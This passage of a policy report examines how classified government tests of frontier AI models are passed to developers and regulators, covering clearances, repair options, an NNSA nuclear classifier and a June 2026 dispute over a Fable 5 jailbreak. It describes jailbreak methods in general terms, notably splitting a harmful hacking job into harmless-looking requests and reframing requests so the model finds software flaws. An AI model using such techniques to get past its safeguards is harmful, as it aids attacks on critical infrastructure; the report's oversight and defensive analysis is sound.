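Other official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that basis, DCSA's industry figures for the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 were 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*, which covers the whole executive branch, shows 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret.

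The wait may not shorten soon. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* says that DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. However, an official told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations have a favourable outcome.

The average wait for a Secret clearance is more than six times the 30-day access period under Executive Order 14409. A developer that waits until it submits a model to seek clearances will therefore almost certainly get the finding too late, unless officials grant temporary access. They can grant it to US citizens, normally for up to a year, if no adverse information has emerged. A temporary Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, so it would not help with a nuclear finding.

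The company's own approval is harder to predict. Jones's guide *Getting a Facility Clearance*, posted on a job board, quotes DCSA as "unable to provide a timeline" and reports that the agency returns 67% of application packages as incomplete. DCSA plans a new computer system that would let it clear low-risk companies faster.

### Homeland Security clearances, read-ins and visits

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a separate programme for critical infrastructure companies. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, DHS decides who is eligible for a clearance and does much of the work that a company's security officer would otherwise do. The company names a contact who keeps records on its cleared employees and reports to DHS, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

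The programme is for sharing cybersecurity information, so it suits the water company in the invented test better than the developer. The official definition of critical infrastructure gives banks and power plants as examples, and it is unclear whether an AI developer would qualify. Early access to a model does not come with a clearance. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has no public criteria even for choosing the "trusted partners" who get that access.

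DHS has not yet dealt with delays in clearing people outside the federal government. At a July 2026 meeting, DHS called the clearance process a significant and complex issue and left it for a later phase of work, according to the advisory committee for state, local, tribal and private-sector access (SLTPS-PAC, 2026). One police officer in Texas had by then been waiting eight months for a clearance.

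A one-time read-in is a briefing that gives someone access to a particular secret without a lasting clearance. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526, the general order on classified information, lets an agency head brief someone otherwise ineligible for access in order to counter an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible, and the information remains classified. If criminals were already using a model to shut down water supplies, the developer's engineers might qualify for such a briefing. An ordinary test before release would not count as an emergency.

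Outside an emergency, an agency can ask for a limited facility clearance covering one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance. The agency must show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The company must still meet the usual conditions, so a limited clearance may not save much time, even though it restricts what the company may see.

A company can avoid the wait for a secure room by sending cleared staff to a government site. GAO calls cleared facilities that hold no classified material "non-possessing". The company and its visitors still need clearances, but the visitors could watch the attack run on the testers' copy of the model and ask about it. They would have to leave any classified notes behind. DHS told SLTPS-PAC that it would look for ways to streamline visit requests, particularly for the private sector.

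### What a liaison may tell colleagues

If the developer's liaison reads the full report at an NSA site, she is not allowed to tell the engineers back at the office that the model is especially good at attacking industrial controllers, or what order of requests gets past its safeguards.

She also may not write either fact in a repair ticket. Even an unmarked ticket would put classified information on an ordinary company network, which GAO calls a data spill. DCSA recorded 815 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025, and *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, an analysis by the anonymous website k4i, says that 58.9% of them were data spills. According to the NISPPAC minutes, the agency that owns the spilled information then decides whether the company may clean the affected drives or must destroy them.

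Putting the sequence in training data could be even more damaging. The sequence would be copied to the training computers and their backups, and the model might learn it so precisely that users could infer it from which requests the model refused. Officials might then have to decide whether the repaired model itself reveals a secret, and the developer might not be allowed to release it even though it is safer.

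The liaison can also give the secret away without stating it. If she comes back from a briefing and moves ten engineers to work on controllers, they will probably guess why. She has more freedom before the briefing, because a developer that already tests all five skills might discover the weakness itself, and under the general secrecy order that result would not be classified. If she orders the same test after reading the report, officials could reasonably ask whether she used secret information to choose it.

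A liaison is more useful when the company is deciding whether to release the model. A facility clearance normally requires a cleared senior manager, so someone with authority can hear the finding and delay the release without explaining why. Restricting access is harder to do discreetly, because blocking only work on controllers would point to the fault. The company might have to restrict other uses as well.

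### Three ways to organise the repair

A developer could rely on one liaison, clear a small repair team, or have the liaison ask the agency for instructions that uncleared engineers may read. In the invented test, the choices compare as follows:

| | One liaison | Cleared repair team | Liaison who requests instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other engineers receive | The designation and total score | Approved training examples | Approved advice on what to test or change |
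| Who can test the repair against the secret sequence | The agency | The team or the agency | The agency |
| Cost to the company | One clearance beyond the required officials | Several clearances, plus a secure room and computers or regular visits | One clearance and time spent negotiating |
| Main risk | An accidental hint, or no repair at all | A spill when work leaves the secure room | Late or vague instructions |

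The repair team gets the most detail, but its work still has to leave the secure room. It could proceed in five steps:

1. The team reproduces the attack on a copy of the model in an approved room.
2. It writes many training examples in which someone splits a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. The examples cover all five skills and leave out the secret sequence.
3. An official checks that the examples do not reveal the sequence or the model's special strength.
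4. The ordinary engineers train the model on the approved examples.
5. The team runs the secret sequence against the repaired model and, if an official agrees, tells the engineers whether it still works.

Running a large model in a secure room could be very expensive because the model needs so many processors. The team could instead carry out the first and last steps at a government site, which would also leave fewer classified files at the company.

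The liaison who asks for instructions needs much less equipment. Before the briefing, the uncleared engineers could list eight possible repairs without using secret information. She would take the list to the agency, which would choose one or answer that none would work. The answer, one of nine, carries at most about 3.2 bits of information, and the official can see in advance what each possible answer would reveal. If the official will not approve "test controllers", the answer might still be "train against jobs split into several requests". That vague answer gives the engineers a much better start than a score of 60.

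For most developers, asking for releasable instructions is probably the best first step. It adds little to the cost of having a liaison and gives the engineers something to work on. Without such instructions, a lone liaison can help managers decide on a delay but can't help the engineers. A repair team makes more sense for a company whose models repeatedly qualify as covered, because the company can reuse the clearances and the room.

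### Foreign staff, job changes and rivals

The developer's employee best suited to make the repair may be a foreign national. The Code of Federal Regulations allows foreign nationals access in rare cases, if they have unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. This access never includes Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence information. A Canadian engineer could read the Secret sequence only if officials did not treat it as intelligence and had approved its release to Canada. Foreign nationals cannot get temporary access.

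The location of the staff can matter too. A company must be in the United States to get the clearance, so Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, would probably have to receive American findings through Google's US offices.

When a liaison leaves, the developer loses the one person who knew the finding, and only another cleared employee can read her classified notes. A replacement with no clearance would wait more than six months on average for one, so a company that depends on this route needs a cleared deputy. Someone who already has a clearance can start sooner. The Performance Accountability Council reports that clearance transfers within the Defense Department take up to two days.

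The liaison may take a job with a rival developer. Her agreement is with the government, so she is still barred from disclosing what she learned. But she will remember which attacks the testers tried, and this might influence her work for the new employer even if she never mentions the finding. People also move from the testing bodies to the developers. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI when it was the U.S. AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. The article does not suggest that she shared any secrets.

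Clearances could also give large developers an advantage over small ones. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues that smaller companies have fewer resources for getting through a classified evaluation. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had agreed with seven AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Those companies already have a commercial reason to employ cleared staff and can spread the cost across government sales. The regulations bar a company from advertising its facility clearance, but not from benefiting from what its cleared staff learn.

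The government could reduce this advantage by sending the same releasable instructions to every developer whose model might share a fault, whether or not the developer has cleared staff. That would also protect more users. Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August what appeal or remediation process developers would have, according to Campus Technology.

### Cleared staff at CAISI and UK AISI

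The same problem can arise inside a testing institute. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, so a developer with a question about a secret result might well ask CAISI. A cleared CAISI employee who had read the NSA's report could discuss only the releasable parts with the developer or with colleagues who lacked clearances. CAISI might need its own liaison to negotiate releasable instructions.

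Specialists from the NSA or the nuclear laboratories could do the classified work through the TRAINS taskforce without joining CAISI's staff. NIST did not say in its announcement how many CAISI employees hold clearances, at what level, or whether any are on temporary loan from a security agency.

UK AISI has had links with British intelligence from the start. When the government set up the taskforce that became the institute in 2023, it put the director of GCHQ on the advisory board. The appointment shows a senior-level connection, but not how many of the institute's testers can read GCHQ's classified material.

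The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on tests and explore staff exchanges. Later that year they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so they have shared at least unclassified results. Classified results are harder to exchange, because a British clearance does not entitle its holder to American secrets. A US official authorized to disclose the information to Britain would have to approve its release. Britain can likewise put conditions on what it sends to Washington. If UK AISI gave CAISI a finding in confidence, American rules would bar a French engineer at a US developer from seeing it, even if the engineer had special permission to read other secrets.

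Microsoft has testing agreements with both institutes, according to Reuters. If UK AISI found the controller fault with its own unclassified tests, it could describe the fault to Microsoft's ordinary engineers while the American finding stayed with cleared staff. If classified US information had led UK AISI to look for the fault, the institute would first need to agree with the US government on what it could say.

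## Whether developers learn enough to fix the model

A developer that learns of a dangerous ability, whether from a summary or from its liaison, still has to fix the model. Its engineers must reproduce the failure, find out how far it extends, choose a remedy and confirm that it works. Some of the facts they need may be secret, but others have unclassified substitutes.

| Step | Facts the engineers need | Possible substitute |
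|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | The requests, the model version, its tools and safeguards, and how often the attack worked | Similar requests that the company writes itself, if it knows what kind to write |
| Find its extent | Which other wordings, tasks and versions fail | The company's own variations on one working example |
| Choose a remedy | Whether the fault lies in the model, in a filter or in the access rules | An instruction from the agency |
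| Confirm the repair | Whether the original attack still works, and how many harmless requests the model now refuses | A retest by the agency for the attack. The company can count the refusals itself |

Reproducing the failure is the hardest step for developers who lack the secret details. If an attack works once in 50 attempts, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing, and may conclude that the testers were wrong. Testers who must withhold the attack may still be able to release its success rate and say which safeguards were on. Engineers would then know roughly how long to keep trying.

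The choice of remedy also depends on how much the developer knows. Retraining changes the model itself and usually takes many examples of requests it should refuse. An expert's description of the danger may be enough for a developer to build a filter, which is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers. A developer that knows very little can still limit access, since that requires only a decision about whom or what to exclude, but the limit may shut out many harmless users.

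An agency can partly confirm a fix itself by running the secret attack on the repaired model and reporting whether the attack still works. It would have to limit the number of retests, because a developer could otherwise fit its model to the hidden test. A filter that blocked every request would also pass, so the developer must check that ordinary users can still do their work, which it can do without classified information.

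### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA have published an unusually detailed example of a safeguard that came out of classified testing. NNSA specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They posed as attackers and tried to get information that could help someone develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

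Anthropic planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but it did not publish what the testers found. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how dangerous the models' answers were, or how much of what the NNSA learned reached Anthropic's engineers.

After a year of testing, the two sides began building a classifier, which in this context means an AI system that sorts conversations, not an official who marks documents. Anthropic describes the work in a post on its research blog:

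1. The NNSA drew on its tests to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read it.
2. Anthropic's staff used the list to build the classifier.
3. They took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic (invented) ones, some worrying and some harmless.
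4. They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels.
5. They refined the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

The synthetic prompts let the NNSA say whether a label was right without explaining the weapons science behind its judgement. They also let Anthropic show how the classifier behaved without handing over its users' conversations.

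Labels also avoid much of the risk of confirming nuclear secrets, because a label marks a conversation as worrying whether or not its technical claims are true. But if the company submits many prompts that differ by a single detail, changes in the labels could still show which detail matters. Three hundred labels can carry up to 300 bits, so an official would have to review the prompts as a set as well as individually.

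In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which Anthropic usually quotes as 96%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were about nuclear weapons, whereas nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real traffic.

The false-alarm rate therefore matters more in use than it did in the test, and the test measured it less well. If about 81 of 300 prompts were harmless, a classifier that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms in ten million harmless conversations.

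Anthropic then ran the classifier on some real Claude traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic did not say how many such prompts the classifier missed.

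All these results come from Anthropic, although the NNSA checked the labels. They do not show that anyone repaired a particular fault, because Anthropic did not publish a before-and-after comparison of the model's behaviour. The classifier flags conversations but does not change the model's knowledge.

The classifier was also slow to arrive. Testing went on for a year before the joint work began, about twelve times as long as the 30-day access period under Executive Order 14409. But a classifier is separate from the model, so a company can keep using the same classifier when it releases a new model. Other companies can build their own, and Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

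### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a fault found by researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors. Because Amazon found it, the case does not directly test how CAISI or UK AISI reports to developers. But Anthropic could study the fault in full, so the case does show what engineers can do when nobody withholds the method. It also shows what happens when a developer has the method but US officials do not explain their concern.

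Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had fewer. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

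Within days, Amazon's researchers found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. By changing how they presented a request, they got the model to identify software flaws that the safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government.

| Date | Event |
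|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy describes the jailbreak to White House officials and the Treasury Secretary |
| 12 June | Officials demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
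| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The export controls required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States, but did not formally ban the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone less than five hours after the letter arrived. The controls ended 18 days after the suspension began, and the public could use Fable 5 again a day later.

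### What the government told Anthropic

Anthropic said in a statement that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential jailbreak. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Its engineers therefore had a technical account of a flaw, but the company had to infer that the government meant this flaw.

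Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. A White House official told Politico that the export controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused a fix.

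Both sides may be describing the same calls. When a company thinks a flaw is minor and asks for evidence, an official who considers the flaw an emergency can hear that as a refusal to act.

They also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied this after further testing. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so others with the report could check its claim.

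The government may have had other reasons for the order. Albergotti reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that, according to a person familiar with the matter, officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, Anthropic's engineers could have fixed the jailbreak without removing the government's main concern.

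### Whether the reasons were secret

Amazon's report was evidently not classified, because Anthropic described its contents publicly and showed it to Katie Moussouris, the head of a private security company.

The government's own assessment may have been classified. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the Defense, State and Energy Departments did not need to approve this kind of letter. His quoted answers do not show whether the evaluation was classified, or whether CAISI had finished one before 12 June.

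Four members of the House had already asked whether Anthropic received the factual basis for the order and a chance to fix the problem. Their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), offered a classified meeting if the department needed one. In an August letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators still called the original concern "undisclosed". The most likely explanation is that the flaw itself was unclassified, but some of the reasons for treating it as an emergency may have been classified. Intelligence about a foreign group's access to Mythos, for example, normally would be.

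### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, its view is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that CAISI's work supported the suspension.

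With the full report, Anthropic could carry out every step of a repair. It reproduced the behaviour, tried the same tasks on other models, chose a filter and measured the result. CAISI provided an outside check. This took at most three weeks from the model's release. Anthropic did not say when the filter was ready, so the technical work may have been faster than the negotiations.

The repair was still incomplete. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers in the few remaining cases would not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The filter also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding, though the company published no figure for the increase. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had at first insisted on safeguards that nobody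 could bypass. The new filter did not meet that standard, so the officials evidently accepted a weaker one.

The government also obtained promises from Anthropic. In its letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department credited the company with "significant progress" and mentioned a commitment to work on protocols and standards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios added that it was unclear how the company had dealt with the original concerns. By 30 June Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). It is therefore impossible to tell how much the decision depended on the filter and how much on the promises.

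Most of the promised information will go from Anthropic to the government. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to certain models and their safeguards, and to tell them about serious jailbreaks. It did not announce that the government had promised to share its findings in return, but it said its technical staff would work alongside government testers, who might show them a failure as it happens. If the test is classified, those staff will need clearances.

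### What OpenAI has said about its reviews

OpenAI has also been through the government's reviews and has revealed little about what it learned. On 26 June it limited access to its model GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. According to Axios, the company said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

OpenAI was more positive about the review of its next model, Astra. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He also expected close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models improved.

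It is unclear from the remarks CBS News quotes whether the reviewers found a fault, whether any finding was classified or whether OpenAI changed the model. "Productive" could mean that engineers received details they could use, or only that the review finished in time for the launch. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place. Altman's comment is therefore evidence that OpenAI was willing to go through the process, but not that the process makes models safer.

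### Whether a filter is enough

Some of this evidence suggests that developers can manage without the secret details. A dangerous ability is little use to an attacker if the model never gives the answer, and the nuclear classifier shows that a company can build a filter from a releasable list. Even developers who know the cause may not be able to make a deeper repair. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, thought the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defensive work (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

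The opposing view is that a developer who cannot see the cause of a problem will fix only the symptom. A company that blocks one technique may not know whether others exploit the same weakness. It may also block far too much because it does not know where the danger begins. Moussouris complains that overactive safeguards hinder defenders while the flaws in their software remain. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, raises the related issue of fairness, since a company cannot contest a decision it does not understand. She proposes that developers receive the evidence and reasoning in writing, with narrow redactions for national security.

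A filter built from general indicators looks more promising for nuclear risks than for hacking. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for critical steps in making a nuclear weapon, so a developer can block a wide range of requests. In cyber security, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Fable 5's filters already aim to block sabotage of water systems and security tests of industrial controllers, according to a list Anthropic published after the model returned. As a result, they block some legitimate work by water companies.

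Such a filter might still fail in the invented test if it judged each request separately, because the attackers split each job into requests that look harmless on their own. An official might be able to release the fact that the attackers split up their requests, and engineers who knew only that would at least build a filter that reads the whole conversation.

The engineers would then have to distinguish attackers from the water company's own staff, who also ask a series of ordinary questions about controllers. They could use the NNSA's method, in which the developer would write several hundred invented conversations and the agency would label them without revealing the secret sequence. The agency could then run the real attack against the finished filter. This would take longer than reading the full report, and the developer would depend on the agency for every correction. But it would address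 the fault much better than a general order to strengthen the safeguards.

Technical detail would not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic had the report and still thought the flaw too minor to justify a withdrawal. The two sides lacked an agreed measure of severity. Anthropic and its industry partners have since drafted one with five levels, from 0 to 4. The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use. An agency could send a developer the level without describing the attack. This would release at most about 2.3 bits of information, and the developer would know how urgently to act.

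Under the draft, a technique scores zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so the government would lower the rating of a technique found in a secret test by keeping it secret. That is reasonable as long as nobody else finds the technique, which the government cannot guarantee. Reviewers may raise the final level for other reasons, such as the lack of a quick repair, but if the reason is secret, the developer would have to accept it without seeing it.

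The five senators asked the administration how it would tell isolated jailbreaks from repairable weaknesses and from abilities that create an unacceptable risk. Knowing which of these officials had found would help a developer even if it learned nothing else. It could probably deal with an isolated jailbreak by adding a filter, but for a wider weakness it would need examples or the agency's help with testing. If officials thought the ability itself was unacceptable and didn't say so, engineers could spend weeks improving a filter that would never satisfy them.

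## Informing regulators who lack clearances

Most regulators that receive only part of a finding cannot fill the gap by testing the model themselves, as its developer can, because they do not have it. Their legal powers also mostly cover companies' records, not intelligence agencies' findings. Some regulators can fine a developer or take a model off the market, so it matters whether they can tell a sound secret finding from a mistaken one.

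### What each regulator decides

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced AI models that share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois is the first state to also require a yearly audit by an outside firm, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

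| Regulator | What it must decide | What it can demand | Access to US secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Whether a developer followed its own plan and reported honestly | Incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models the company uses internally | Through staff whom a federal agency has cleared |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same | Similar reports, with incidents due within 72 hours | The same |
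| Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency, and its Attorney General | Much the same, with yearly audits from 2028 | Similar reports, with incidents due within 72 hours, and a redacted audit report | The same |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Whether a developer has controlled a model's risks, and whether to restrict or withdraw the model | Documents, and access to the model for the Office's own tests | Through cleared staff, if the United States approves the release |
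| US federal bank regulators | Whether banks can use a model safely | Banks' records and on-site inspections | Through their own cleared staff |
| Private auditors in Illinois | Whether the developer obeyed the state law | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Only if the auditor has a clearance |

The two state laws that set out these duties most fully, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, let officials pass incident reports to the federal government. Neither provides for federal agencies to send findings to the state. Both exempt certain reports by developers and their employees from public records requests, but the exemptions do not mention summaries from federal agencies. A state would need another exemption to promise to keep such a summary confidential.

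The invented finding about industrial controllers might fall outside both laws anyway. Under both, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. In the invented test, people split the job into requests and gave them to the model in order, so a developer could argue that the model had meaningful human oversight. A nuclear finding would fit better, because both definitions include expert-level help with a nuclear weapon.

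A developer's uncleared engineers might find nothing unusual in their own tests, and the company might publish that result even though its liaison has read a secret report that contradicts it. Illinois forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The engineers would have acted in good faith, but the liaison would have known better and could not lawfully have corrected them. Illinois allows redactions for national security or to comply with federal law, and the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, so the state would at least know that something was missing.

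Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but its law has no procedure for holding back a model because a test found it dangerous. The EU AI Office can hold back a model for that reason. It can also run its own tests or appoint experts to do so, so it may need only a hint about what to test. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. It covers the Commission but does not oblige the United States to share anything.

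State officials can get clearances under Executive Order 13549, which President Obama issued in 2010. A federal agency must sponsor them, and their access is normally limited to Secret information. The order also lets governors receive classified information without a background investigation, but they may not extend that access to anyone else. The governor of Illinois could therefore hear the controller score but could not share it with uncleared officials who enforce the state's AI law.

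### What a regulator can check

Testing agencies could inform a regulator in four ways, which differ mainly in how much the regulator has to take on trust.

| Method | What the regulator can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no certificate | Who issued it, when, and for which version of the model | The score, the quality of the tasks, and whether the danger concerns its own sector |
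| Cleared officer inside the regulator | The full reasoning, if the officer may see the entire report | Uncleared colleagues cannot check the officer's conclusion |
| Cleared independent assessor | That a second body reached the same result | The evidence itself, and how independent the assessor really is |
| Public threshold with secret tests | Whether the limit is sensible, and how the model does on open tests of the same ability | Whether the secret test measured that ability properly |

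### A certificate from the testing agency

A certificate is the quickest method, because the designation "covered" can be unclassified even when all the evidence for it is classified. A useful certificate would have to state which abilities the agency tested, whether the safeguards were on, and when the result expires. It could include a digital fingerprint of the model, so a regulator could check that the developer is selling the version the agency tested.

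The regulator would still need to know how often the test is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the test flags nine of them but also wrongly flags nine of the other 90. Half of the 18 flagged models would be harmless, while only one of the 82 unflagged models would be dangerous. A bank regulator could reasonably worry less about an unflagged model but should ask for more evidence before acting against a flagged one. An agency could publish estimates of its error rates without revealing any of the tasks, though it would first need a larger set of tasks to check the test against.

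Regulators could infer little from a missing certificate, since the model might have failed, gone untested or still be under review. Because the US scheme is voluntary, the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. De Mooy suggests letting companies say that their models successfully completed the 30-day review, which would rule out all three possibilities for those models.

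The issuer's reputation also matters. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. The EU AI Office might reasonably treat an NSA certificate as grounds for running its own tests on a model, but it would have trouble defending a decision based on the certificate alone.

### A cleared officer

A regulator could instead employ a cleared officer to read the full report. In the invented test, the officer would see that the model completed 18 of 20 controller tasks. The officer could also ask the testers whether their simulated controllers resembled the ones that local water companies use, which the regulator could not learn from a certificate.

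But the officer would have to keep the answer from uncleared colleagues. If the head of the agency has no clearance, the officer could recommend a decision but not share the evidence behind it. The agency would have the same problem when explaining its decision in writing, because its lawyers, the developer and the public would all expect to read the explanation. The officer could ask the NSA to approve a question for uncleared staff to put to the developer, such as how its safeguards treat a job that a user splits into several requests. The regulator could then use the developer's answer openly, as ordinary evidence.

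Clearing an officer suits federal regulators best, since they can sponsor their own staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, already clears people for Restricted Data. A state needs a federal sponsor, so the federal government decides whether the state's officer may see the federal finding the officer is supposed to check. First clearances for contractors' staff take more than six months on average. If state officers wait as long, a state should apply before it has concerns about a particular model.

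### The proposal for independent assessors

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for outside assessors. It answers her objection that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard for covered models. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. Liu names four candidates:

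- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

These centres have experience of AI and cybersecurity work, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers' money. Auditors in Illinois are less independent because the developer chooses and pays them, although the state bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

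A centre that is independent of developers may still depend on the NSA. Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that such a centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four of the centres Liu names, and the NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that gives its sponsor frank technical advice may still hesitate to tell a state regulator that the sponsor got a result wrong. Twelve federal agencies together sponsor 42 such centres, so the government could choose one with a different sponsor, such as an Energy Department laboratory.

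Liu accepts that an assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. She models the division of labour on FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP's record on speed is mixed. According to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*, xAI's chatbot Grok had to satisfy more than 400 security controls and a third-party assessment to gain the programme's High authorisation, which one accounting firm estimated could take a couple of years. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete a new, faster route at a level similar to the old "moderate" one.

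If the assessor began after the NSA had finished, even a few extra weeks would be too long for a 30-day access period. The assessor could do most of the work before any model arrives by checking the tasks and scoring rules. It could then re-mark a sample of tasks for each model, which might take days rather than weeks. If the NSA had mis-scored ten of 100 tasks, re-marking 20 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake.

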